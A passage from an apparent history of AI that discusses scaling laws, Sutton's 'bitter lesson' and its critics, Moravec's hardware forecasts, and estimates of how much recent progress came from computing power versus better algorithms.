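The contest did not tell a laboratory how much a computer ten times bigger would help. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for this, a scaling law, for language models. Such a model gives a probability to every word-piece that might come next. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word-piece that actually came next. At a loss of 2.0, p is typically about 13.5 percent, and at 1.8 it is about 16.5 percent. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss L fell smoothly with training compute C:

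L = (C / C₀)^−0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. To get from a loss of L₁ to L₂, a laboratory must therefore multiply its training compute by (L₁ / L₂)²⁰. Going from 2.0 to 1.8, a 10 percent fall, takes

(2.0 / 1.8)²⁰ ≈ 8.2 times as much.

Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power. Moravec thought the PDP-10 fell short of the eye by about the same factor.

These are poor returns, but small falls in loss can bring abilities that people value. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained that year with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, could translate sentences or add two-digit numbers when given a few examples in its instructions, which its predecessor mostly could not do. Nobody could have predicted those abilities from the formula, which predicts only the loss.

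In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that laboratories had been dividing their computing badly between larger networks and more text. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, learned from 1.4 trillion word-pieces and beat one with 280 billion weights that had learned from 300 billion, for about the same training compute. They also fitted a formula with a floor, since some of what people write next is unpredictable:

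L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of word-pieces. For a model like Chinchilla, ten times more computing, divided evenly, cuts the part of the loss above 1.69 by about 30 percent but the whole loss by only 4 percent. Others who refitted the data got somewhat different constants, so the exact floor is uncertain.

Scaling laws made large computers less risky to buy. A laboratory could train a series of small models, fit a line to their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before paying to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. Moravec had attempted something similar with his scale of what robots can see at each computing speed, but he based it on what had already worked, and nobody could have used it to justify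 a budget.

### Who paid

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months instead of every 21 months. For leading language models, compute has grown fivefold a year while price-performance has improved 1.49-fold, so the remaining factor of about 3.4 must come from more chips and longer runs. Epoch AI also found that the largest training runs have become about 2.4 times more expensive each year since 2016, so higher spending accounts for most of that 3.4-fold increase.

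Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet. If price-performance had improved by 49 percent a year between the two models, the same money would have bought fewer than 200 times as much computing. The remaining factor of several million came from bigger budgets and longer runs.

According to Moravec, the computers used for AI research had not become faster because the money spent on each one fell as fast as speed per dollar rose. After 2012, spending on each training run rose along with speed per dollar, so the computation used per run grew by the product of the two increases. Moravec had not expected this, since he had given up hope of a very large AI project by the end of the 1970s.

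Moravec's objection to running robots on supercomputers, that machine time cost far more than a driver's wages, was sensible, but it assumes that every task needs its own expensive machine. Training a language model costs a great deal, but it is done once, and millions of customers can share the cost because each answer takes comparatively little computing. Moravec saw part of this when he proposed that factories train robots on large computers and copy the results into each one, but he did not conclude that somebody might then pay for very large computers long before a cheap one matched the brain.

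### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He gave the falling cost of computing as the ultimate reason.

Sutton argued that the computing available to a researcher hardly changes over the few years of a project, so the surest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This helps quickly and satisfies the researcher, but it makes the program complicated and hard to scale up. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing becomes available, and a cruder general method that uses it overtakes the specialized program. Sutton named two methods that seem able to use any amount of computing, search and learning. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to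 write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover those contents.

He took his cases from the fields this history has already covered. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov while most researchers were working on ways to use human understanding of the game. He wrote that Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers at first put enormous effort into avoiding search, and that effort proved useless once programs searched on a large scale and learned by playing against themselves. Vision researchers had looked for edges and standard shapes such as cylinders, or used hand-designed descriptions of small image patches, until deep learning made these methods obsolete. AlexNet's closest rivals in 2012 still used such patch descriptions.

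Speech recognition fits Sutton's account less neatly. He wrote that in the competition ARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat methods built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. But Harpy, which won in 1976, relied on a hand-written grammar and left out some of the statistics used in Dragon, an earlier system based on hidden Markov models. Hidden Markov models prevailed only in the 1980s. This is still compatible with his argument, since he accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. Chess is also a less clear example than he suggested, because Deep Blue's evaluation of positions relied a good deal on grandmasters' knowledge.

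*Bitter lesson*, an online encyclopedia article, lists two later studies in Sutton's favour. One examined 20 years of papers from the main computer vision conference and found strong adherence to his principles, which is better evidence of what researchers adopted than of why it worked. The other compared methods in reinforcement learning and found that general techniques for keeping neural network training stable did much better than improvements designed for reinforcement learning. This is a direct test of general methods against specialised ones, but it doesn't show that computing matters more than ideas, because the techniques for stable training were ideas too.

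### How Sutton differs from Moravec

People often cite Sutton and Moravec together, but they made different claims. Moravec thought AI's abilities rise when researchers get faster machines, and he tried to work out when the machines would be fast enough. Sutton's claim was about which methods work best as computing power grows. He did not predict dates or estimate the brain's computing power.

One can hold either view without the other. If computers stopped improving tomorrow, Moravec would expect AI to slow down, while Sutton's argument would give researchers a good reason to go back to building human knowledge into their systems. Someone could also accept that general methods win in the end and still believe, as McCarthy could have, that when they win depends on when somebody invents the right one.

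Moravec's history also makes Sutton's complaint look a little unfair. Sutton criticised researchers for working as though their computing power would stay constant, but for anyone at a laboratory between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, it did stay about constant. Expert systems were a reasonable response to that limit, and they became a mistake only when people kept using them after the machines improved.

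Sutton's claim is harder to refute than Moravec's because Sutton set no time limit, whereas Moravec named decades. A hand-built method that leads for ten years does not contradict Sutton, since a general method may still overtake it.

### The human work that scaling leaves out

Brooks answered within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks, the great success of learning in vision, depend on a structure people designed to recognise an object wherever it appears in the image. People also choose the architecture, collect and label the data, and design special chips, he added, and a child learns from far fewer examples. He argued that the better lesson is to count everything a solution requires, including the human ingenuity it shifts from one part of the work to another. He also warned that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip,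 was slowing.

Brooks was right about the slowing, but training compute kept growing because companies bought more chips. In 2020, researchers at Google ran a fairly clean test of his point about convolution by training a vision transformer, a network without most of convolution's built-in assumptions about images. With ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but with 300 million photographs it did better. Built-in structure thus helps a great deal when data is scarce but can become a hindrance when data is plentiful, much as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

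The computer scientist Shimon Whiteson, then at Oxford, disagreed with Sutton's reading of the history. In his view, researchers discarded old ways of building in human knowledge because they had found better ways to do it. Convolution, memory cells and attention, which transformers use to relate each word to the others, are human insights about how to learn. Researchers tried many such ideas and discarded nearly all of them, but modern AI depends on the few they kept as much as on computing. He also thought Sutton drew the wrong conclusion from the world's complexity, because search and learning become hopeless in a complex world unless they start from the right assumptions.

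Much of this dispute is about what counts as knowledge. Sutton allowed for convolution in his essay, and few people would compare it with the 25 million rules of Cyc. He mostly attacked attempts to write down the answer. Whiteson's examples are assumptions about the form of the answer, which take a few lines of code. The Microsoft experiment with 34 layers supports Whiteson, because the extra computing made the results worse without one of these small assumptions.

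Max Welling, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, argued that every learning program needs data or assumptions, and that with enough data it needs few assumptions. A Go program can generate unlimited data by playing against itself, because the rules of the game are exact. A self-driving car cannot generate the rare events of real roads this way, so it needs a model of the world to handle situations it has never met. This distinction explains Sutton's examples fairly well. Chess programs can also generate their own data, and speech and vision programs succeeded once people had collected a great deal of it.

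In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that an idea may win because it suits the computers and software of the day, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had the essentials of deep networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to the long rows of multiplications these networks require. Graphics processors happened to suit this work. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to pick out cats in video stills. A year later, another group did the same job with two ordinary processors and four graphics processors.

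Hooker's argument complicates Moravec's because it means that MIPS alone are not enough to describe a researcher's machine. Graphics processors, for example, would have done little for rule-based programs, which gain little from parallel computing. Hooker's argument also weakens Sutton's evidence. Some methods may look general partly because the industry has spent fifteen years building chips for them, and a better method that needs a different kind of machine may never get a fair test.

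### Doubts about language models in 2025

Sutton does not fully accept language models as an example of his bitter lesson, though they seem to be the best one yet. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also build in human knowledge because they learn from what people have written. He expected them to run short of text and be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He also objected that a model trained to imitate people has no goal of its own and learns nothing from the consequences of what it does.

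His precedent is Go. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had started from human games. But Welling's distinction applies here, since a conversation has no rules by which a program could score itself. Mathematics and programming offer a partial substitute because a computer can check the answers, and since 2024 developers have used reinforcement learning on such problems to train language models that had first been trained on text. These models combine the training on human text that Sutton rejects with the reinforcement learning he recommends, and they have improved fastest where answers are easy to check.

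Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet and later led research at OpenAI, told the same interviewer in November 2025 that an age of research had lasted from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thought AI was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". Text for training is finite, and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform what the models can do. He stressed that they generalise much worse than people. He also noted that some of the decisive ideas had needed little computing. AlexNet used two graphics cards, and the Google team that introduced the transformer in 2017 trained it on one machine with eight.

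This is close to McCarthy's view, except that Sutskever assumes researchers already have big computers. The examples of discoveries made with little computing power can mislead because they leave out the failures. If thousands of groups each try an idea on a few GPUs, the successful idea will seem to have needed little computing power, even though the groups together used a lot.

A month later, Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher who now works on testing AI systems, took the opposite side. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) named the view that AI ability grows with computing power the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traced it to Moravec's 1976 essay. He had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for vision when, in early 2021, a simple system whose initial training used far more computing outperformed them. He spent an afternoon walking in a park in shock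 and came to accept the view. He thinks every engineer has to go through something similar in a field they know well, and that many sceptical colleagues did so in 2025.

Albanie's experience illustrates Sutton's lesson well, but he goes further than the evidence when he claims that scaled-up search and learning beat hand-engineered methods every time. He also repeats Moravec's claim that AI researchers' computing power stayed flat for thirty years, though purchase records support this for little more than a decade. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post in reply, agreed that enough computing power is necessary but argued that it is not sufficient, because language models are a limited design. The post proposed combining neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with step-by-step symbolic reasoning.

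Albanie pointed to measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on software tasks and records how long those tasks take skilled people. In early 2024 the best model it had measured completed half of the tasks that take a person about five minutes. By the end of 2025, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error. METR has since revised its method, and in May 2026 it estimated the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

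Progress does not seem to have halted immediately after Sutskever expressed his doubts, though he had not predicted that it would. The measurements can't show that computing alone was responsible for the progress, because developers changed their training methods over the same two years. They also provide little evidence of how well a model would generalise elsewhere, because they cover software tasks, where a program can often test its own work.

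### Moravec in 2026

In April 2026, Moravec agreed to an interview after giving almost none for about two decades. Dan Kagan-Kans's profile of him appeared in New York magazine that summer. Moravec told the magazine that AI was more or less on the course he had predicted and would not take much longer. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of the profile, he declined to claim much foresight and said that sometimes one is just lucky. He also recalled that McCarthy had insisted a 1960s mainframe would be enough for human-level intelligence. Moravec thought such a machine was ten million times too slow, and said this disagreement was the main reason he wrote for the public.

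Moravec admitted to one large mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities, and he had not taken neural networks seriously, although Hinton worked on them down the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. They looked to him like an imitation of a structure nobody understood, and he compared them to the bamboo control towers that islanders built in the hope of attracting aircraft. The success of ChatGPT surprised him.

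Moravec had argued that with enough computing power researchers would find workable methods by trial and error, without a theory of intelligence, and neural networks are a good example. His analogy of a shingle that flies with a big enough engine describes them better than it describes anything he was building. But he could not tell which of the methods around him would succeed, even though Pomerleau's network steered the Navlab at his own institute in the late 1980s. A funder who accepted Moravec's argument in 1988 and asked him where to spend the money would probably have backed the wrong programs.

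Admirers sometimes credit Moravec with more than he forecast. The date in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, was for computing power. He expected a personal computer to reach ten trillion operations a second, his estimate for the brain, in about 40 years. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports Kagan-Kans's judgement that the forecast ended up on target although the method was crude, since it combined a doubtful estimate of the brain with a straight line for hardware that in fact improved unevenly. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), written for the interview, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern called the price forecast remarkably accurate, having once found this way of thinking close to numerology.

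The forecast can be compared with graphics cards that ordinary customers could buy:

| Graphics card | Year | Price | Trillion FLOP per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 2010 | $499 | 1.6 | 1.5 GB |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | $699 | 11 | 11 GB |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | $1,599 | 83 | 24 GB |

Measured by these peak speeds, cheap hardware passed the 1988 estimate by 2017, about ten years early. By 1998 Moravec had raised the estimate to 100 million MIPS, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s. This was an excellent forecast of speed, since the RTX 4090 comes close, though a graphics card reaches such speeds only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. The card has much less memory than Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS calls for. A machine of that speed should have 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times as much as the card.

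No graphics card from 2017 or 2022 made a desktop computer think like a person. The abilities that made people remember Moravec came from data centres, and more from training models than from running them. One of the questions that a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, suggested to Gwern contrasts Moravec's estimate of the cost of the computing needed to run a mind with modern developers' enormous spending on training to make running cheap. At 100 trillion operations a second, one machine would take about 100 years to train GPT-3 and about 160,000 years to train Grok 4. Moravec assumed that cheap brain-sized hardware would mean human-level machines, so he got roughly the right decade for a reason that has little to do with what happened.

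### The robots that did not lead

Moravec expected artificial intelligence to come through robotics. In the late 1990s he predicted that robots would reach the level of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040, with reasoning coming last, on top of perception and movement. In a 1995 Wired interview, archived by Elon University, he said that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. *Hans Moravec* (1998), an interview for the website Robot Books.com, opens with the complaint that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away, and Moravec asked for patience.

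Progress came in the reverse order. Language models write programs and pass professional examinations, but no robot can reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. In January 2026 Brooks reviewed predictions to which he had attached dates, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026). In 2018 he had written that no robot would physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028, and he now saw no general solution in sight. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg said that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, but are not close to human dexterity. At a conference in China, most of an audience of thousands, many of them robotics engineers, voted that humanoid robots would not replace most human workers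 by 2050.

In one sense Moravec had foreseen this. His best-known observation, Moravec's paradox, is that it is easier to give computers an adult's reasoning than a one-year-old's perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract thought only recently. The paradox has held for movement, but vision has turned out easier than he suggested, since programs could name the objects in photographs years before they could hold a conversation.

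But robots have not caught up even though computing power grew a billionfold, which is evidence against the claim that computing power set the pace. The most likely reason is a lack of data. Language models could be trained on trillions of words that people had already written for other purposes, but nobody had kept a comparable record of what hands do and feel. In 2023 researchers from 21 institutions pooled their recordings of about a million robot movements. At 20 seconds each, that is less than eight months of one robot's activity. A robot must also work in real time on a computer it can carry or reach without delay, which was Moravec's original difficulty, and it can break things while it learns.

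Driving has gone better, and companies did collect data for it, over many years and at great expense. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers without a driver on board, although Brooks objects that companies have quietly changed the definition of "self-driving", which used to mean that no remote person gave the car instructions. Moravec reports more modest progress in household robots. According to Huxiu, he and his wife have owned several generations of robot vacuum cleaners, and the current one is the first to do what he expected in the 1980s.

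## How much progress comes from computing power and how much from algorithms

Chess programmers could measure the gains from better machines and better programs separately by running old software on new computers, and Karpathy did much the same with the 1989 digit reader. Researchers can't rerun the whole history of language models this way, so they estimate how much less computation newer methods need to do the same job and compare that reduction with the growth in the computation laboratories use.

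### Splitting a gain in two

Suppose a network needs 100 units of training compute to reach a certain score, and a year later a better design reaches it with 33. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled. If laboratories also use five times as much training compute in the second year, their best network is as good as one that the old methods would have produced with 15 times as much. Researchers call this product effective compute:

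growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in efficiency.

Because the two factors multiply, no fraction of the 15 belongs to either. But their logarithms add, which gives

share of compute = ln(growth in compute) ÷ [ln(growth in compute) + ln(growth in efficiency)].

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, compute's share of progress, measured in natural logarithms, is 1.61 ÷ (1.61 + 1.10), or about 59 percent. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, the share falls to 1.61 ÷ (1.61 + 1.79), or about 47 percent. One reason to use logarithms is that each tenfold increase in training compute seems to improve language models by about the same amount.

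Researchers have a fairly good estimate of how fast training compute grows for leading language models, about fivefold a year. Their estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency vary much more.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The first careful measurements of algorithmic progress came from problems with a clear definition of success. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. Robert Bixby compared versions of a program for linear programming, a method of finding the best use of limited resources, and found that it became over 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. Johannes Fichte and two colleagues studied programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Programs from 2019 running on a 1999 computer solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on a 2019 computer, so software and hardware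 contributed about equally to progress over those twenty years. In vision, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 networks could match AlexNet with a forty-fourth of the computation, a gain of about 1.7 times a year.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms and found that many had hardly improved. For problems with a million items, between 30 and 43 percent of the families had improved faster than hardware.

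For language models, Ho and colleagues collected 231 networks from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had scored on predicting Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They started from the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a network's error from its number of weights and the amount of text it learned from. They then treated each network as if it had more weights and more text than it really did, by an amount that grew each year, and found the yearly increase that best fitted the scores. The computation needed to reach a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

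The estimate by Ho and colleagues, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies that better algorithms were worth about 22,000 times as much computation. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold in that period, so its share of the progress by the logarithmic formula is 58 percent. But Ho and colleagues found no algorithmic gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, because nobody had trained the old designs at today's scale.

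They also divided the credit another way, by changing one factor at a time, such as the size of the network or the amount of text, and averaging its effect on the error over every possible order of changes. By this method, larger networks and more text account for 93 percent of the improvement between a transformer of 2018 and GPT-3, but only 59 percent of the improvement between two older designs of 2012 and 2016. Over all their comparisons, the share of compute ranged from 60 to 95 percent. The division therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

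### Higher estimates since 2023

A model's ability to predict text does not fully indicate what it can do, and most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, soon become too easy to distinguish the best models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking tests together, much as examiners can compare a pupil who took only an easy exam with one who took only a hard exam if enough others took both. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of ability, on which the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

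To work out how much of the gain came from algorithms, they assumed

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much a model gains from more computation and b is the quality of its algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the different sizes within a generation by the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could get the same rise by multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so efficiency grew about sixfold a year. On this account, better algorithms would have supplied about 0.3 of the 0.55 units without any growth in compute.

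The estimate is very sensitive to k. It is fourfold a year with the Llama 2 models and twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 models, because the latter gained less from their extra computation and the formula attributes the rest to algorithms. The overall range is from no gain to fiftyfold. When the team used the models with the best algorithms instead of the most able models, the estimate was ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. The team's central estimate attributes slightly more than half of the progress to algorithms, even though one member was Albanie, the defender of the "Compute Theory of Everything".

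MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level with the least training compute. The estimate includes improvements made after the initial training on text, such as teaching a model to reason step by step before it answers.

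| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Share of compute if training compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 | 62% (47–73%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most able models | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1–50 | 47% (29–100%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), best algorithms | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 9 times | 3–40 | 42% (30–59%) |
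| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | – | 28–37% |

MIRI's figure is the hardest to compare with the others. It measures how little computation a developer needs to match a result another developer has already achieved, which is easier than advancing the best models. A small model can be trained on a larger one's answers, and the computation that went into the larger model is not counted in the smaller one's total. Models that reason at length also use more computation for each answer, and later models may score better partly because benchmark questions have leaked into their training text.

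The apparent agreement among the lower estimates is weak evidence that they are correct. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in 2026, lists three figures of roughly three to four times a year. They are the 2024 estimate above, a guess by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and a figure based on falling prices.

"Algorithmic" may also be the wrong word for much of this progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the gain may come from better data. In an experiment for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared improvements in network design with improvements in training text. The 2019 text was a filtered collection of about nine billion word-pieces from web pages that Reddit users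 had linked to, while the newer collections drew on the whole web and used trained filters to pick out useful pages. On what they call a naive reading, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from the text. If so, Lenat and Feigenbaum could claim part of the credit that the formula gives to McCarthy's side, because choosing what a program should read is a way of giving it knowledge.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

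In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared performance in five fields with the logarithm of the computing power used. They fitted a straight line and calculated how much of the variation in performance it accounted for.

| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
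| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Weather | 18–22 | Error in forecast temperature about a third of a degree Fahrenheit lower | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In all five, each equal step in performance required multiplying computing power again. American weather forecasters increased their computing power nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The error in their three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

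Programs improved over the same years as computers, so a line fitted to performance and computing power attributes to computing power any improvement that came at the same time. The last column therefore doesn't show computing power's share of the progress. In chess, the fitted gain of 242 points for a tenfold increase in computing power is about 73 points per doubling, but a doubling was probably worth only 50 to 57 points when the program stayed the same. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

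Direct tests give better evidence than the fitted lines that computing power caused the gains. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a faster machine would improve the forecast, and they use such tests to justify buying one. The evidence for some other fields is thin. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate the computing power used, and the oil figures come from BP alone because the data for three other companies were too sparse or unreliable.

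Go had the loosest fit, perhaps because a new search method transformed the programs in 2006. In 2008 the developers of MoGo, which used this method, ran it on supercomputers. The method had made supercomputers worth using, so it is hard to say how much of MoGo's performance came from the method and how much from the hardware.

### Algorithms that pay off only on large computers

The formula assumes that a better design saves the same proportion of computation on a workstation as in a data centre. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by looking for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, undid its modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. The separate savings should have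 multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Even with other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes, the total stayed under 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which saves more computation at larger scales. LSTMs, the networks with memory cells that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, were the leading language models before transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to about 10²² FLOP, their estimate for a typical notable training run in 2023, gave a ratio of 352.

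A small difference in how steeply error falls with training compute can produce this effect. Suppose the avoidable part of an LSTM's error falls as C^−0.08, where C is training compute, and a transformer's falls as C^−0.10. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the transformer needs compute proportional to C^0.8, so the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.2. Each thousandfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes this ratio about four times larger, though neither design has changed.

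The researchers could reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of it came from the change from the LSTM to the transformer and from the better balance between network size and text that DeepMind found in 2022. But the researchers had to extend curves from networks of at most 29 million weights across several orders of magnitude, and they note that LSTMs might scale better if tuned as carefully as transformers.

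If they are right, laboratories with small computers gained much less from the new algorithms than the published rates suggest. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, about what a single modern graphics card performs in a few minutes, the whole period's algorithms might have cut the computing needed by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 they give for ten years of hardware improvement. The yearly rate also depends on the baseline. A sequence of ever larger transformers improves in efficiency by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

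Scale also affects who can discover a new method. A design that beats its rival at 10²² FLOP may look no better, or even worse, at 10¹⁶, so a researcher with a small computer would sensibly discard it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly distinguishes improvements that depend on large computers from those that do not. It puts the gain from the transformer at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

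So part of what the formula credits to algorithms may really belong to computing power. Suppose half of a threefold yearly gain, in logarithms, would have disappeared if training compute had stopped growing. Then compute's share is not 59 percent but

(ln 5 + ½ ln 3) ÷ (ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 80 percent.

The correction can also go the other way. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer gave laboratories a productive way to use much more computation. If so, some of the growth in compute resulted from an algorithmic advance. Nobody knows how large either correction is.

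### Can researchers and machines replace each other?

Finding a new algorithm takes people as well as experiments, so progress depends on how much a field has of each. Hanson told Moravec in 1998 that his toy model needed a production function, a formula that gives the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and amount of computing power. Economists have recently begun to write and estimate such formulas, mainly to work out whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress by themselves.

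A common choice is

output = (½ Pʳ + ½ Mʳ)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ,

where P is the number of people, M is the amount of computing, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one replaces the other. If σ is far above 1, a laboratory short of machines can make up for it by hiring. If σ is close to 0, people and machines are like drivers and buses, and adding one without the other achieves nothing.

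The formula can complete Moravec's toy model, in which a laboratory spends the same amount on researchers as on machines. The table gives the rate of research when he dismisses people and puts their salaries into computing, compared with the rate for the original 1,000 researchers:

| Researchers | Total computing | Rate if σ = 0.5 | Rate if σ = 1 | Rate if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
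| 500 | 1.5 | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| 125 | 1.875 | 23% | 48% | 74% |
| 10 | 1.99 | 2% | 14% | 57% |

Moravec's doubt that ten researchers could make all the discoveries in time therefore amounts to a guess that σ is low. The equal weights are a convenient assumption, and the table counts total computing, whereas he cared about the speed of each machine. Still, the answer for ten researchers varies almost thirtyfold depending on σ, and neither man had a value for it.

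Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, research computing and human labour were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing amount of computation that an experiment on the scale of the best models requires, σ came out near 0. For example, if a company's research computing and the computation needed for a full-size experiment both grow fivefold in a year, the company can run no more of these experiments than before, however many people it hires to plan them. Whitfill and Wu's measures of research computing and wages were imperfect, so their estimates don't settle which model is better.

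In a later paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) distinguish the computing used for experiments, for running AI systems that help with research, and for training the final model. A shortage of any of these could slow progress, as could a shortage of people or data. According to METR (2026), where two of the researchers work, these simple models are meant to judge whether AI abilities will start to grow faster.

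*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) also allows for duplicated effort. In its model, research depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and doubling the total effort less than doubles the rate of progress because people working in parallel repeat each other's work. This answers Hanson's remark about waiting for cheap hardware and then hiring millions of people. If the rate of progress grows as the square root of effort, 20,000 researchers would achieve in one year only what 1,000 researchers achieve in about four and a half years, not twenty. By design, the model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training, which Moravec would have thought the most important part.

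A public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible gives one direct measurement of the labour behind better algorithms. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, and that each one-percent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, by METR's very uncertain estimate. At that rate the whole gain took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time. Most of the hours went into ideas that failed. This is the trial and error Moravec described, though on a model small enough that each trial needs little computing power.

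Forecasters often need to divide progress between compute and algorithms before these questions are settled. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing and half from better software. An even split is one of many within the range of the estimates.

### What the figures can say about 1960 to 1990

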